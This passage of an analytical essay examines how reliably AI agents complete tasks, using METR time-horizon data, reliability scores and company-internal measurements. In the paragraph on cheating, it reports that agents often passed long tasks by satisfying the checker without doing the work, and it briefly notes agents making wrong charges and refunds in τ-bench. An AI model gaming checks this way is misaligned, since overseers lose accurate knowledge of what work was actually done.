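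Repeated runs can help to separate them. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the rate rises as a task goes on, the two short runs should both succeed more often than the long one does. Zhao found this second pattern for all five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, nine of ten leading models showed it, but none showed it clearly when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people. The method also assumes that difficulty varies in the same way among short tasks as among long ones, which nobody can check with these data. Zhao's results are therefore evidence against a falling failure rate, but they don't establish whether the rate is constant or rising.

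METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always completed could already rely on it for those, even though its average success rate was about 50%.

Consistency over several runs also comes sooner than the 80% horizon suggests. Zhao cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. At the current pace, that is a lag of only four and a half months. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, all four runs would succeed half the time only if each run had an 84% chance of success, so the lag would be longer than the one for 80%.

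### From 80% to 99%

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same pace (every 207 and 204 days in the 2025 paper). If METR is right, the lag between the 50% and 99% horizons stays steady as long as the doubling time does, but its length depends on the ratio between the two horizons, which nobody has measured.

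Different curves give very different ratios. METR's curve is 1/(1 + (*t*/*T*)^β). The analysis that changed Ord's mind used the Weibull curve, 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^κ). If the 50% horizon is six times the 80% horizon, β is about 0.77 and κ is about 0.63. The table shows the lag behind the 50% horizon, assuming that horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
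|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 31 months | 35 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 46 months | 54 months |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve agree up to 90% reliability but diverge above that, where there is the least data. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 99% horizon would be 23 minutes with a constant failure rate, four minutes on METR's curve and two minutes on the Weibull curve.

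All three estimates fall in a range where the time a task takes people is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. A slight improvement in an agent could therefore raise its 99% horizon from two minutes to 20. A further tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, is much harder.

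Errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect the lags less than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that these errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that scales every horizon equally also leaves the ratios between horizons unchanged.

Cheating is a more serious problem. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. An agent that often satisfies the checker without doing the work is far below 99% reliability, regardless of which curve fits its score.

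With those reservations, the curves give a testable forecast. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an agent should complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time by about April 2027 assuming a constant failure rate, January 2028 on METR's curve, and May 2028 on the Weibull curve. Agents passed 50% on such tasks in early 2025, so the lag would be two to just over three years. The forecast covers only tasks like METR's, and extrapolating a steady trend failed for CIFAR-10 in 2022.

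### Scoring reliability directly

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability itself instead of deriving it from success rates. From their five runs of each GAIA and τ-bench task, they scored 15 models on three properties, each from 0 to 1:

- Consistency has three equally weighted parts: whether runs of the same task have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar amounts of time and money. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04.
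- Robustness is accuracy under harder conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. If rewording reduces accuracy from 80% to 72%, that part scores 0.9.
- Predictability depends on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The score is 1 minus the average squared error, so an agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong.

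The overall score is the average of the three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

Reliability improved only slightly overall over 24 months, but some parts of it improved much more than others. Agents' confidence now matches their average success rate more closely, and recent models break far fewer rules in τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation. Consistency of outcomes is still low. Small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task.

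One objection to this work is that reliability is redundant, because a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. The researchers reply that no current agent is close to perfect accuracy, that a less capable system can be very reliable within a narrow range, and that the parts of reliability have improved unevenly as accuracy rose. This reply is convincing for current agents but gets weaker as accuracy approaches 100%, because having so few failures leaves little room for inconsistency. For an agent with the same chance of success on every task, the outcome score rises from 0.64 at 90% accuracy to 0.96 at 99%.

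The scoring formula also makes the trend harder to interpret, because an agent that always fails a task gets the maximum consistency score for it. Suppose an old agent always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 60. A new agent always solves 60 and solves the other 40 in three runs out of five. Accuracy rises from 40% to 84%, and the number of tasks the agent solves every time rises from 40 to 60, but the outcome score falls from 1 to 0.62. The consistency score can therefore stay flat even as users can depend on agents for more tasks. The share of tasks that an agent solves in all five runs would be a better basis for forecasts.

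Some of the study's limits could change its results in either direction. It used one software set-up per benchmark, and stronger models have come out since the newest ones it covers, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The combined score can't be converted into failures per thousand tasks, so extending its trend would not show when agents will reach 99% reliability.

### Work outside the benchmarks

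METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, unlike most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

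Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with METR's trend. For the same models, an 80% horizon extrapolated from METR's results was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, performance on real work is 18 or 19 months behind the benchmark. Against the best models of September 2026, Naam's ratios are 133 and 177, which imply internal 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and a lag of more than two years.

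Those ratios probably overstate how unreliable agents are. Naam estimated the METR side of the ratios from a general index of AI capability instead of measuring it. Naam also discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible. If 15% of requests were impossible as written, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to score 80% overall. With a constant failure rate, that alone would make its 80% horizon nearly four times shorter. Impossible requests could therefore explain part of a 33-fold difference, but hardly all of it.

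For some kinds of work, agents have not reached the headline milestone, so the lag hasn't begun. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved agents largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is harder to do when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded.

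### Short lags or long ones?

People who expect short lags point to the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and that simply extrapolating this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. The argument is about capability, but faster progress would also shorten the lag in reliability. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, the lag to 99% would shrink from 22–35 months to 11–17 months, with no change in the ratio between the horizons. AI researchers working around the clock would also supply the growing effort that makes Karpathy's nines arrive faster.

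People who expect long lags doubt that reliability improves at the same pace as capability. Rabanser and colleagues found that it had not, and they want developers to design agents specifically for reliability. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's trend had predicted.

The evidence favours shorter lags for tasks with checkable answers, because the 80% horizon has kept pace with the 50% horizon there and developers can train agents on their failures. It favours longer lags for ordinary work, though the company data cover only a few months. Several measurements would separate the two views:

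| Measurement | If reliability keeps pace with capability | If it is a separate problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 50% to 80% horizons | stays near six or falls | grows with each generation |
| Tasks an agent solves in all five runs | rises a few months after accuracy does | falls further behind accuracy |
| 80% horizon in companies' own work | doubles about every 3.6 months | doubles much more slowly |
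| Agents' ability to predict their own failures | improves on open-ended tasks too | stays flat, as on GAIA |

METR could also test the 99% forecast without waiting for better agents. It could take an agent with a 27-hour horizon and give it 1,000 different tasks that each take a person ten minutes. A constant failure rate predicts about four failures, METR's curve predicts 19, and the Weibull curve predicts 27. The tasks would need careful checking first, because if 1% of them were broken, they would add ten failures.
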